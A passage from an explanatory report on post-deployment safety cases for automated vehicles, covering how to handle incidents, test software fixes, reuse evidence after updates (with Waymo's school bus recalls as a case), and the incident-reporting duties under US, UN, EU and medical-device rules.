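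Zoox's engineers may have considered smoke, but this example shows that a fallback can work as designed and still leave a problem, because a vehicle that stops inside a fire scene may block the firefighters. A safety case that relies on stopping should therefore also cover how the vehicle leaves the scene, and how long that takes if the remote staff are busy.

### Revising the case after a discovery

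After an incident, the operator should first limit exposure, usually by narrowing the ODD. Waymo did this on freeways and also in spring 2026, during a recall over flooded roads. In the recall, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

The operator then has to reopen every claim that relied on the pattern being absent or harmless. Suppose a delivery vehicle drives through a closure marked with projected light and nearly hits a worker. The encounter counts towards the 26 that trigger a review of U. If the monitor raised no alarm, the encounter also counts against the claimed miss rate, and the track trials that supported a low harm rate after a miss may have been too easy, because the vehicle drove on. Engineers should search the old logs for similar closures, since somebody may have labelled one as an ordinary street.

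Engineers should fix the software until it passes variations of the scene as well as the exact scene. They should work out which features might have mattered and vary them, such as the colour of the light, rain on the road, the angle of approach or a lorry in front. For Waymo's closures, the company's description of the defect suggests a test in which the vehicle has to avoid another hazard beside the cones. The system could pass a test with cones alone and still set the wrong priorities. For a chat assistant, variations include rewordings of the request.

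A separate team should withhold some of the variants from the engineers who write the fix. If the repaired vehicle passes only the variants those engineers had, it has probably learned those examples rather than the general pattern. The team should also test neighbouring categories. After the April incidents in Phoenix, Waymo improved its vehicles' response to freeway closures, yet a month later other vehicles drove between cones in the Bay Area.

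### Evidence after an update

Every fix creates a new version of the software, so the operator needs an argument for reusing earlier results such as the track trials and the simulated runs. There is a simple limit on how much it can carry over. The new version can fail only where the old one would also have failed or where the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters in which the versions behave differently

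Suppose the operator replays the 20,000 logged encounters through both versions and they respond differently in 100. The second term is then about 0.5%, or 50 times the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000. Even if the operator found no differences, the rule of three would limit that term only to 1 in 6,700, which is still above the allowance. Replay alone therefore cannot show that the old result applies to the new version. Engineers also have to examine the differences one by one, rerun the simulations and collect new encounters. Other road users in a replay do not react to what the new version does, so engineers have to keep that in mind when they interpret the results.

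Frequent releases limit how much evidence an operator can collect on each software version. A fleet that encounters 500 road works a day and gets new software every two weeks collects 7,000 encounters per version. If none of them ends in harm, they support an upper limit of about 1 in 2,300 on the rate of harm per encounter. The operator would need about 60 days without harm on one version to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

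Waymo's difficulties with school buses show that a software update can harm safety as well as improve it. The first recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault or made it worse. Vehicles that had stopped for a bus would start again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how its analysis of a rising rate of such events led to a quick fix, which is how an indicator is supposed to work.

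The incidents continued, however, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining two from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after it. This timing is limited evidence that the fix was inadequate. The faulty software was in use for 11 weeks before the fix, and about a year has passed since, so most incidents would have come afterwards even if the fix had prevented three quarters of those that would otherwise have occurred. The later incidents do show that the fault remained, and a safety case that had marked it as resolved would need to reopen that claim.

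### Legal duties

American rules for automated vehicles concentrate on crashes and defects. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order is not designed to collect near misses, such as a vehicle entering a closed lane without a collision, which would give the earliest warning.

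After a recall, the manufacturer also has to report on its progress. For the June recall, NHTSA (2026) asked Waymo for eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful when owners must take their cars to a garage to have a faulty airbag replaced, but Waymo's software reached the whole fleet in two weeks. Whether the remedy works matters more, and the operator can measure that only by monitoring.

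UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires manufacturers to have a process for monitoring safety-relevant incidents after the vehicles are on the road and for dealing with any gaps they find. Manufacturers must also report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Vehicles that need type approval are mostly exempt from these duties because the EU regulates them under separate laws. A general chat assistant is not automatically high-risk, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

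US rules give medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The Food and Drug Administration can also approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make to a device's software and how it will test each one. Although not legally required to, the delivery vehicle's operator could write a similar plan before the next update, specifying which tests the new version must repeat and which results would stop its release.
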